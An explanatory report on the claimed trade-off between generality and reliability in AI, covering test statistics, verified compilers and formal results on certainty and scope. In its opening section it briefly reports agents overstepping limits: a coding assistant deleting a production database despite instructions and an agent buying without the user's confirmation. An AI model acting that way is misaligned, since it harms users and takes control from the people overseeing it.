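# Generality and reliability in AI systems, from expert systems to general agents

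## What is meant by generality, reliability and verification

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems do one thing, such as sorting email, while others, such as ChatGPT, take almost any request a person can type. Generality, or scope, is the range of tasks, inputs and settings in which a system's makers intend it to work. People who build, buy and regulate AI often say that the more a system can do, the less anyone can rely on it. A more careful version of this claim is that a broad system may work perfectly well, but nobody can show that it does. *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025) presents a strong form of the more careful version, in which only systems that stay within tightly bounded worlds can have complete formal guarantees.

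The question has become practical because companies now give open-ended work to agents, AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists recent failures. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An agent's mistake can do harm before anyone has a chance to check it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until someone acts on it. If broad systems must fail more often than narrow ones, it makes sense to keep them away from such work or to build a narrow system for each part of it. If the problem is only that nobody can measure how often they fail, the effort should go into better evidence.

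### The basic terms

Reliability is how consistently a system does what people require of it under stated conditions. A pocket calculator that gives correct sums on a fresh battery but wrong ones on a flat battery is reliable only under the first condition. NIST, the US standards institute, adopts an international definition that also ties reliability to a given period and given conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers could not use test results from one environment to predict failures in another. AI researchers call the usual cause distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs people used to build or test a system and those it receives in use.

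Reliability is different from capability. Suppose two agents each complete 80 tasks out of 100. One fails on the same 20 tasks every time, and the other fails on a different 20 each day. Their average scores are equal, but a user can work around only the first agent's failures. Rabanser and colleagues therefore assess reliability separately from accuracy, using twelve measures, and note that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits.

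A reliability figure also depends on what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim means nothing without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Under their definition, a system fails if it reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning, and succeeds if it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. A plain accuracy score counts the first case as a success and the second as a failure.

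A specification is a statement of what counts as correct behaviour, precise enough to check a system against. Arithmetic provides one for the calculator. A company can write one for a spam filter by requiring it to agree with the recipients' own labels on, say, 99 messages in 100, although two recipients may disagree about the same newsletter. Writing one for a chatbot is much harder. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) describes the intended function of systems that generate text or images as trustworthy, factual, safe and contextually appropriate output, and that of agents as reasoning, planning and safely pursuing goals in changing surroundings. But an examiner cannot mark an answer as "appropriate" without first deciding what the word means in that case, and a general system has to handle a great many cases.

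Verification means establishing, by proof or by testing, that a system meets its specification. An engineer can test the spam filter by running it on new messages and counting its mistakes. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification for every input in a defined set. A calculator that adds two whole numbers of up to eight digits accepts 10<sup>16</sup> different pairs, too many to test one by one, but an engineer can prove from the circuit design that it adds every pair correctly. The proof does not cover other operations, such as square roots, or physical failures, such as a flat battery.

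Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that the evidence is good enough for a stated use. For example, an examination board makes such a decision when it adds a calculator to its list of permitted models, but the listing does not justify using the calculator for drug doses in a hospital. Rabanser and colleagues write that certification in aviation and nuclear power requires systems to behave consistently, limit the severity of their failures and degrade predictably under stress. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

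Certification depends on the quality of the evidence behind it, and regulators sometimes accept weaker evidence than they asked for. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall their earlier paraphrase of the aviation software guidance of the early 1990s. In that paraphrase, regulators required a very low failure probability, conceded that nobody could prove one in practice, and accepted another, insufficient method. They acknowledge that some readers called this a caricature. Evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues want engineers to retest the affected parts whenever a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes, which can happen often with a commercial chatbot.

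The "stated use" is the difficult part for general systems. McDermid, Jia and Habli observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. For a driverless car, that context is the operational design domain, which is the stated set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car may run. Safety work on the most advanced language models typically concerns matters beyond any particular application, such as whether a model could evade human control.

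### Four ways of building a system

The oldest technique in this report is the hand-written rule. A programmer, often after long interviews with an expert, writes rules such as "if the sender is unknown and the message asks for a password, mark it as spam". An expert system chains many such rules to reach a conclusion. Anyone with patience can read the rules and trace how the system reached an answer, but this doesn't show that the rules are good.

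A neural network has no such rules to read. It consists of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake on an example. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how early layers in an image network may come to detect edges, which deeper layers combine into shapes and faces. A network trained as a classifier outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Nobody can easily say why the network produced a particular label, but a tester who has the correct labels can count the errors.

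A foundation model is an AI model, now usually a very large neural network, that developers train on broad data and then use for many different tasks. The best known are language models, which first learn to predict the next word of a text. Bengio and colleagues note that this training aim only partly matches what developers want the model to do, which is to give accurate and helpful information. The same model may underlie products in medicine, finance and education, so one fault can appear in all of them.

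To make an agent, developers usually connect a foundation model to tools and run it in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Such a system can fail in ways that can't be seen in any single output. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong even though no component appears to have failed.

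### The failure claim and the verification claim

The common saying about generality combines two claims that need different evidence. The failure claim is that broader systems fail more often than narrow ones at the same task. The verification claim is that it is harder to establish how often, or how, a broader system fails.

A system can be reliable without being easy to verify, and vice versa. Suppose a spam filter has a single rule, which sends every message containing the word "invoice" to the junk folder. Anyone can work out in advance what it will do with any message, but it is a terrible filter because it loses real bills and lets through every fraud that avoids the word. A chatbot that happened to answer every medical question correctly would be more reliable but far harder to verify. Its makers could not demonstrate its reliability beforehand, since nobody can list all the questions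 and doctors would have to check the answers.

The chatbot is a made-up example, but safety engineers have worried about its equivalent for decades. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini distinguished achieving a required level of dependability from gaining confidence that a system has achieved it. They reported a common fear that some systems could meet their requirements and still be impossible to validate. In their 2011 retrospective, they again argued that demanding requirements more often exceed what engineers can demonstrate than what they can achieve. They also rejected any single limit for all software, since safety-related systems range from nuclear protection programs a few lines long to large air traffic control networks. This fits the verification claim only loosely, because a system can be large without being general.

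More recent writers apply this worry directly to general systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, find that general-purpose AI can exceed the context-specific bounds of established assurance methods. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) says that foundation models lack the strong theoretical grounds that aerospace and medicine have for trusting that safety test results hold beyond the cases tested.

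The two claims are connected in one way. If a broad system's failures are hard to measure, any figure for them deserves less trust, including the figures people use to support the failure claim.

### Reliability in the *International AI Safety Report*

The first International AI Safety Report (2025) defined reliability as a system's ability to "consistently perform its intended function". The glossary of the 2026 edition adds "under the conditions for which it was designed", which brings the definition closer to ordinary engineering usage. The main text of that edition refers instead to what the developer or user intended. Reliability in either sense is hard to define for a general-purpose model, because the model has no short list of design conditions and its developer and user may intend different things.

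Bengio and colleagues sort the failures into five kinds. Three can affect any AI system. It may hallucinate, meaning it presents invented information as fact, such as a court case that never took place. It may fail at basic reasoning, such as arithmetic. It may also fail on unfamiliar inputs, for example by misclassifying an image because the background lighting changed. The other two kinds concern agents. An agent may misuse a tool, for instance by sending a user's private picture to an outside service, and several agents may work against one another. Agent failures carry higher stakes because people have fewer chances to step in.

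The 2026 edition finds that AI systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025 and that hallucinations had become less likely. But it also finds that mistakes on complex tasks remained common and that no combination of methods delivered the reliability that critical fields require.

Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances for AI. They attribute this partly to AI's many possible uses, which make it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way a system could fail. In one study they cite, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

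This evidence supports the verification claim well, but the failure claim much less. The failure rates that the 2026 edition gives for reliability cover only general-purpose systems, with no comparison to narrow systems on the same task. There was also a period in which systems became both broader and more reliable, which is hard to reconcile with the cruder versions of the trade-off between generality and reliability.

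### Comparisons that can test the claims

The most direct test of the failure claim is to give a narrow system and a broad one the same task. For example, a purpose-built translation program and a chatbot can translate the same thousand sentences, and the same judges can score both. But the broad system is usually newer and much larger, so if it scores higher, the reason may be its size or newer design rather than its breadth.

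Tracking one system as its scope grows avoids some of the problems of comparing different systems, because the makers and much of the method stay the same. For example, a company that expands its driverless cars to a second city can compare accident figures from before and after. But its engineers will have fixed old faults in the meantime, so the figures combine the effects of the expansion and the repairs.

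Researchers can also test the same model on different kinds of work, such as multiple-choice questions and then an open-ended task like planning a trip. A drop in performance is evidence about how the model handles open-ended work, but it does not show whether a narrower model would have planned the trip better. Part of the drop may also come from the marking, since judges will agree less about what makes a good trip than about which multiple-choice answer is correct.

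The loosest comparison uses the same kind of test in different decades. For example, specialists have graded machine-written medical advice since the days of expert systems. The cases, the graders and medicine have changed since then, so small differences in results mean little, but a large loss of reliability over fifty years of growing generality should still be visible.

For the verification claim, the failure rate in the same cases matters less than how much work it took to establish that rate and how far the result holds beyond the test conditions.

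Confounds affect all of these comparisons, and they bias the results in different directions. People give broad systems harder tasks, often ones that no narrow system could attempt, which makes generality look worse than it is. For example, an agent that fails at three in ten software projects is not necessarily less reliable than a spam filter that misfiles one message in a thousand. Techniques also improve with time, and most broad systems are recent, which makes generality look better.

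Survival is the third source of distortion. If only the narrow systems that worked stayed in use, the old record will make narrowness look better than it was. *Early Expert Systems* (Gill, 1995) offers a rare check on this, using a telephone survey to trace an important subset of the commercial expert systems in a 1987 catalogue. Most had fallen into disuse by 1992, and about a third were thriving. Gill found that many were short-lived because users had not accepted them, their developers had left, or the company's priorities had moved on, rather than because they had missed technical or economic targets. Since survival did not depend mainly on quality, it distorts the record of expert systems less than one might fear, though a catalogue of commercial applications would probably have left out prototypes that never worked.

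## Why a broader system should be harder to test

Engineers had reasons to believe the verification claim well before anyone built a general AI system. A broader system accepts more varied inputs and has more uses that need evidence, and a correct answer is harder to define. These reasons do not support the failure claim.

### Covering every input

Suppose a factory controller reads five instruments, and each can show 100 levels. There are 100<sup>5</sup>, or 10<sup>10</sup>, possible combinations. A computer that runs a million tests a second would cover them all in under three hours. If the engineers can compute the right answers, they will then know exactly where the controller fails.

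This method can't work for an image classifier that takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a picture consists of 150,528 numbers. Each number can take 256 values, which gives about 10<sup>362,500</sup> possible pictures. The classifier doesn't need to handle most of these, because they are static that no camera would produce. But nobody can write down the set of pictures that cameras do produce, so nobody can say how much of it a test has covered.

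Raw size does not settle the matter, though, as the example of the pocket calculator suggested. Two 64-bit numbers form 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and testing an adding circuit on all of them at a billion a second would take some 10<sup>22</sup> years. Yet a proof that the circuit is correct fits on a page. A simple adder works in columns, as children do on paper. Each column takes two binary digits, *a* and *b*, and the carry *c* from the column before. It produces a digit *s* and a new carry *c′* such that

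*a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*c′*

Each of a column's three inputs is 0 or 1, so an engineer has eight cases to check. If every column obeys the equation and passes its carry to the next, the sum is right after one column, therefore after two, and so on up to 64. The eight checks and this induction together cover all 2<sup>128</sup> pairs of 64-bit numbers.

Engineers can also use a system's structure to reduce the number of tests they need. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 40 tonnes doesn't need to try it with 30, because a lighter load puts less stress on the same parts. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this kind of continuity. It fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when an identifiable stress gets too high, so passing one test is poor evidence that it will handle similar inputs correctly.

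### CompCert, a broad program with a proof

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, accepts infinitely many programs, written for any purpose. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes a machine-checked proof that covers all of them. The proof shows that if CompCert accepts a source program, and that program never performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array, then the compiled code behaves as the source program prescribes. Behavior here means whether the program finishes and what it exchanges with the outside world.

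The proof is possible because C programs, however varied, combine a limited number of constructs according to fixed rules. The 2009 version translated them in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages, and the team could prove each pass correct separately. If every pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole translation. The proof for a pass can use induction on the steps of the running program, much as the adder's proof works column by column.

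Leroy describes another way to get the same guarantee. An unproved program does the translation, and a proved checker compares each result with the original and rejects any that it cannot confirm. The checker can be much smaller than the translator. It will reject some correct translations, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike. That result is the sort of impossibility theorem that some researchers hope to find for general AI.

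The guarantee does not cover mistakes in the programmer's own C code, and a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem. In 2009 the proof did not cover the parser, which reads the source text, or the assembler, which produces the final binary code. Testers who fed random programs to an early version found wrong translations that came from the unproved front end, but none from the proved passes.

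Berard and Kreckel discuss the CompCert compiler's part in the safety case for software that can shut down nuclear reactors in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026). They cite studies in which its bug rate was orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers. They also acknowledge that the proof depends on unproved code that engineers have to trust. That code included the step that expands memory copies into processor instructions, but they have now written a proved replacement for it.

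Regulators have begun to give credit for such proofs. The CompCert project announced in March 2026 that the compiler had qualified for use with a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, the first time an applicant could use its choice of compiler to claim certification credit for critical avionics software. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, explains in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) that proofs about the source code can now replace some tests of the compiled code. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini hoped that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem. CompCert comes close to being an example, despite the enormous range of its inputs.

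A wide range of inputs does not rule out verification, but the inputs need a common structure that a proof or a test can use, and somebody usually has to build the system around it. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only for systems that engineers have designed to suit it. Leroy's team did this by writing most of CompCert in the same software that checked the proof. Requests to a chatbot are all strings of characters, but nobody knows how to derive the right answers from that shared structure.

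### How many clean tests are enough

Without a proof, testers have to rely on samples. Suppose that a system fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, testers look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Therefore

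*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had reported operations without complications. After 60 such operations, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above about 5% at that confidence level, but not a rate of 2%.

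By the same rule, 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs about 4,700 tests in total for the same assurance. The tests also have to resemble real use and be independent of each other, so 3,000 rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to 3,000.

Now suppose the system has 1,000 uses, and its maker wants to guarantee a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each. If nothing is known about how the uses relate, each needs its own 3,000 tests without a failure, or 3 million in total. Drug regulators face a smaller version of this problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule of three also applies to subgroups of patients, such as age groups. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial has a given side effect, but only 300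 of them are over 80, the upper bound on the side effect's rate is 1 in 1,000 for the whole trial and 1 in 100 for the over-80s.

Even with 3 million tests, each of the 1,000 guarantees has a 5% risk of error. If every use failed at a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 50 would still pass by luck. To keep the chance of even one such false pass below 5%, the maker can replace 0.05 in the derivation with 0.05/1,000. This changes the 3 to 9.9 and raises the total to nearly 10 million tests.

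A maker who needs to know only the average failure rate can run far fewer tests. If the mix of uses is known, testers can draw 3,000 requests at random from it. If none fails, that supports an average failure rate below 1 in 1,000, whether the system has ten uses or ten thousand. The average may be enough for a product that writes advertising copy.

But an average can hide a dangerous use. Suppose one request in 2,000 asks about drug doses for infants, and the system gets every one of them wrong. This adds only 1 in 2,000 to the average failure rate, and a random sample of 3,000 requests has a 22% chance of containing none of these questions. The mix of requests can also change, which is another case of distribution shift. If the product becomes popular with parents and these questions grow to one request in 100, the system will fail at least ten times as often as the bound allowed, although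 nobody has changed it.

Breadth therefore makes testing harder most of all when every use has to be safe, or when the mix of uses is unknown or changing. Both conditions often hold for a general agent that people can use however they like.

### Very low failure rates

The aviation target of one catastrophic failure per 10<sup>9</sup> flight hours makes the sampling problem much worse. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3 billion failure-free test hours to show that a system meets the target, or some 340,000 years on one unit. People use similar arithmetic to estimate the very large mileages needed to show that a driverless car is safe.

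In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate that if a system has one chance in 10<sup>9</sup> of failing during a ten-hour mission, engineers testing one unit should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for a failure. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would cut the wait to 114 years, but they note that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief. An observer who starts out knowing nothing and sees *t* hours without failure should give even odds that the system will last another *t* hours. Even odds of surviving 10<sup>9</sup> hours therefore require 10<sup>9</sup> hours of failure-free operation. These figures answer different questions, but all of them are far too long for practical testing.

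One shortcut engineers have tried is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system and found that nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Frequent faults appear early, so those that remain are rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the records of six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

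Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 10<sup>12</sup> runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment that tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail too.

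A flight-control computer has a narrow job but still faces this barrier, so breadth is not the cause. The computer processes ten or more inputs a second, and hardly any of them may go wrong. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with the same target but only one input a month would need 16 days of testing, at a tenth of a second per test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Breadth multiplies the number of uses that need such a figure, and often makes it impossible to rely on a proof instead.

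### Deciding what counts as correct

All these calculations assume somebody can tell a failure from a success. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini observe that fast, cheap computers allow much more simulated testing than was feasible twenty years earlier. The doubt is then about the test oracle, the person or program that marks each answer right or wrong. Butler and Finelli had already warned that marking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

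An adding circuit can be tested by comparing its answers with those of a second adding circuit. A request for a tactful letter declining a wedding invitation has no equivalent check, since two sensible judges may disagree about whether the result is tactful. If they disagree about one letter in 20, no number of tests will establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because the rate of disagreement is 50 times the failure rate.

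Engineers can check a task that has many right answers if they have a precise test of whether an answer is acceptable, which they lack for the wedding letter. C lets compilers choose the order in which they evaluate parts of some expressions, and Leroy's general definition of a correct compiler allows for this by accepting any behaviour that the source program permits. The reactor software that Berard and Kreckel describe starts as a diagram of connected blocks, which a program can convert into code in several valid orders. A separate checker accepts any order in which each block runs after the blocks whose results it needs.

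Writing such a test takes work even in favourable cases. C has an international standard, yet Leroy's team still had to specify details the standard leaves open, such as the sizes of data types and the result when a sum is too large for its storage space. A company that wants its chatbot to be "helpful" has a much less precise description to work from.

A broad system also needs more requirements, and these can conflict. A bank may want its assistant to keep customers' affairs private and also to warn people about fraud. These rules conflict when a customer asks whether the account she is about to pay belongs to a known fraudster. With *n* requirements, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict. Ten requirements make 45 pairs, which a committee could review in an afternoon. A thousand make 499,500, which would take one person about 20 working years to review at five minutes each.

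That figure probably overstates the work of checking pairs. Most pairs of requirements will never apply to the same request, and a careful author can group requirements to rule out thousands of pairs at once. However, some conflicts arise only when three requirements apply together, and a thousand requirements form about 166 million groups of three.

### When many tasks depend on one skill

The figure of 3 million tests depends on the assumption that testing one use provides no evidence about another, which is often too pessimistic. A language model that extracts dates from invoices, contracts and medical notes may use the same skill for all three. If its mistakes come only from that skill, 3,000 tests without a failure on a mixture of documents support a guarantee for every kind of document. If 1,000 uses depend on 20 separate skills, the total is 60,000 tests. The number of tests needed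 grows with the number of separate ways to fail, which may be much smaller than the number of uses. The adder is an extreme case, since all 64 of its columns follow one rule.

A standard way to account for such evidence in statistics is to build it into the prior belief. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior information is especially valuable when testers have seen no failures, and that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when people use it in later decisions. On this view, a tester who ignores a model's record on 999 similar uses when judging the thousandth discards good evidence.

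Littlewood and Strigini accept that experience with similar products is evidence about a new one, but they found no convincing measure of similarity for software. They ask, for example, whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that carries out the pilot's commands electronically, and if so, how similar. An outsider might expect success at one to carry over to the other, but has no way to tell how much.

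They also calculate how confident a good record should make an observer who begins with no opinion. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* of its past projects, the estimated chance that it will succeed on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. By the same formula, if a model has met its reliability target on all 98 uses that testers examined, the estimate for the next use is 99%. This is valuable evidence for a company choosing a writing assistant, but it falls well short of a guarantee for each use, since about one new use in 100 would be expected to miss the target. The estimate also holds only if the new use resembles the old ones.

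Evidence from other tasks helps less when the required failure rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand hours. The observer must already believe the odds are almost even before the test begins. Evidence from related tasks would have to justify nearly all of that initial confidence, and few records of those tasks are long enough to do so.

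Tasks that rely on a shared skill also share its faults. If the date-reading model confuses the American and European orders of day and month, it may do so in invoices, contracts and medical notes. Testers are more likely to find such a fault because it can show up in any of the three, but it does more damage if they miss it. Experiments are needed to measure how well success on tested tasks predicts success on new ones. Depending on the result, assuring a system with 1,000 uses could take anywhere from 3,000 tests to several million.

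## Attempts to state the trade-off as a law

A single law relating generality to reliability looks unlikely if the effort needed to assure a broad system can vary a thousandfold with its structure. Some researchers have still tried to state one. *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, proposes an explicit formula, which has the advantage of being precise enough to refute.

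### Certainty multiplied by scope

Floridi measures the certainty of a system *M* by its worst input:

*C*(*M*) = 1 − sup<sub>*x*∈*I*</sub> Pr[*f*<sub>*M*</sub>(*x*) ≠ Spec(*x*)]

Here *I* is the set of inputs, *f*<sub>*M*</sub>(*x*) is the system's output for the input *x*, and Spec(*x*) is the correct output. The supremum, "sup", is the highest error probability on any input. A system that is always right has certainty 1, but one that answers a million questions correctly and always gets one other question wrong has certainty 0. Floridi describes certainty in terms of what people can prove about a system, but the formula contains only the actual chance of error. Taken literally, it is closer to the failure claim than to the verification claim.

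Scope is the sum *S*(*M*) = *K*(*I*) + *K*(*O*), where *O* is the set of outputs and *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so its complexity is about a million bits. Floridi's examples are a single-digit calculator, with a small scope, and GPT-4, with a very large one.

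However, Kolmogorov complexity measures how hard a set is to describe, and a huge set can be easy to describe. A one-line program can generate every string of up to 10,000 characters, including nearly everything people type into a chatbot. A list of 1,000 random telephone numbers is a far smaller set but has a far higher complexity. Whether a chatbot has a wide scope therefore depends on whether *I* contains every string it accepts or only the meaningful requests, which the definition doesn't specify.

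The conjecture is that there is a constant *k*, between 0 and 1 and the same for all systems, such that every "sufficiently expressive" AI system satisfies

*C*(*M*) · *S*(*M*) ≤ *k*

If *k* were 0.9, a system with perfect certainty could have a scope of at most 0.9 bits. A system with a scope of 900 bits could have a certainty of at most 0.001, so it would fail at least 99.9% of the time on its worst input.

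Floridi offers four grounds for the conjecture. In logic, more expressive languages tend to make automated reasoning slower or impossible. In learning theory, the number of examples a learner needs grows with the complexity of what it might have to learn. The other two grounds are Rice's theorem and the no-free-lunch theorems, which support the conjecture less than they seem to. He leaves open whether anyone will prove the inequality, but guesses that it is an empirical regularity, a pattern that holds in practice without being a theorem.

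### The disproof

In *No Universal Hyperbola*, Immediato (2025) accepted Floridi's invitation to test the conjecture and showed that it is false. Kolmogorov complexity has two standard versions, and Floridi did not specify which he meant, so Immediato addressed both.

In the prefix version, no valid program may be the beginning of another, which lets the computer tell where a program ends. The empty program, with a length of 0, is the beginning of every program, so if it were valid, no other program could be. Every valid program therefore has at least one bit. This makes *K*(*I*) and *K*(*O*) at least 1 each, and scope at least 2. For any system with a certainty of one half or more,

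*C*(*M*) · *S*(*M*) ≥ ½ × 2 = 1 > *k*

A program that answers yes-or-no questions by simulating a coin toss has a certainty of exactly one half, so even this program breaks the bound.

The plain version has no such rule about where programs end, and the minimum of 2 bits disappears. Immediato constructs a counterexample for this version. There are only 2<sup>*T*+1</sup> − 1 binary programs of *T* bits or fewer, so at most that many objects can have a complexity of *T* or less. But there are infinitely many finite sets, so for any *T*, some of them have a complexity above *T*. The counterexample uses one of these as its set of outputs and any finite set as its inputs, stipulates which output is correct for each input, and stores the pairs in a lookup table. The table is right every time, so its certainty is 1, and its scope can be arbitrarily large. A larger *k* would not help, since a table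 whose outputs have a complexity above a million bits would break a bound of a million.

Floridi could reply that a lookup table isn't "sufficiently expressive". But he explains the phrase only as ruling out trivial devices with extremely restricted domains, which hardly describes a table with an arbitrarily complex set of outputs. Immediato argues that a definition strict enough to exclude such finite systems would also exclude the examples that motivated the conjecture. He also notes that scope is in bits while *k* is a pure number. Measuring scope in bytes would divide the left side of the inequality by eight, so whether the bound holds can depend on the unit. Rescaling could remove the coin toss as a counterexample, but not the lookup table.

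The disproof shows that perfect systems of wide scope exist mathematically, not that anyone could build or check one. A table that answers every possible message of 100 characters, using only the 26 letters and the space, needs 27<sup>100</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>143</sup>, and someone has to supply the right answer for each. The disproof therefore doesn't rule out the looser idea that certainty takes more resources as scope grows. Floridi's points about slower reasoning and larger samples support this idea because they concern the time and data required, although the verified compiler shows that a wide range of inputs can be manageable when it has the right structure. *Epistemic Trade-Off* (Immediato, 2025), an earlier critique, called the intuition compelling but objected that no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and that the certainty and scope of a real system depend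 on the people and the setting around it.

### Systems that never make a mistake

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. They define a system as accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know", and as trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

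The proof adapts arguments by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Suppose a system *A* judges whether computer programs are well-behaved, meaning that they always finish. In the simplest version of the proof, *A* always finishes and gives the same answer each time. Panigrahy and Sharan then write a program, *G*, that runs *A* on *G*'s own code. If *A* answers "well-behaved", *G* loops forever. If *A* gives any other answer, *G* stops at once.

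An accurate *A* cannot answer "well-behaved", because *G* would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So *A* gives some other answer, and *G* stops. Anyone who assumes that *A* is accurate can therefore conclude that *G* is well-behaved, yet *A* can never give that answer. A person who doubted *A*'s accuracy could not complete the proof. Retraining *A* to recognise *G* would not help, because the same recipe produces a new program that causes the same problem for the retrained version.

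Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit of *T* steps, so the result doesn't depend on programs that might run forever. For any *T*, there is a program with a short proof that it will not finish within the limit, but an accurate system has to answer "don't know" about it unless the system itself runs for almost *T* steps.

The theorem limits how powerful the reasoning of an error-free system can be, whether the system has one task or a thousand, so it does not describe a trade-off between reliability and generality. It holds even for a tool that only checks whether programs finish. It does not apply to systems that occasionally err. A model that gives one wrong answer in a billion is not accurate in this sense, so the theorem does not rule out its reasoning at human level. Even an accurate system might lose very little by abstaining. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that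 it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, though they speculate that general-purpose systems may run into self-referential ones.

Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the theorem to calibrated systems, which may answer with probabilities. If such a system outputs "halts" with a probability above zero, the program's true chance of halting must be within 0.25 of that probability, and the same goes for "does not halt". They construct a program that runs the system on the program's own code many times to estimate how often it answers "halts". The program loops forever if the system answers "halts" more than half the time, and stops if it does so less than half the time. Any probability above zero of answering "halts" is then wrong by more than 0.25. A calibrated system that always finishes can therefore never output "halts" for this program, although the program halts with a probability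 of at least 0.99.

The system has to stay within the 0.25 margin for every program. Weather forecasters are usually held to an easier standard. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance, but some individual forecasts may be far off. The extension permits imprecise answers, but it doesn't cover a system that is badly wrong on rare occasions.

### Rice's theorem

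Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether they ever delete a file. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Floridi and others treat this as evidence that nobody can fully verify a general AI system.

But the theorem is about arbitrary programs. "Adds two numbers correctly" is a property the theorem covers, so no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it adds correctly. The proof for the 64-bit adder is still possible because it covers only one design. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) use Rice's theorem to reach a similar conclusion in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. No program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy a given test of its outputs, but developers can assemble systems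 from parts with proven properties. They add that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes. If its input has *L* bits, a tester could in principle try all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs, so the obstacle is the amount of computation needed, not Rice's theorem.

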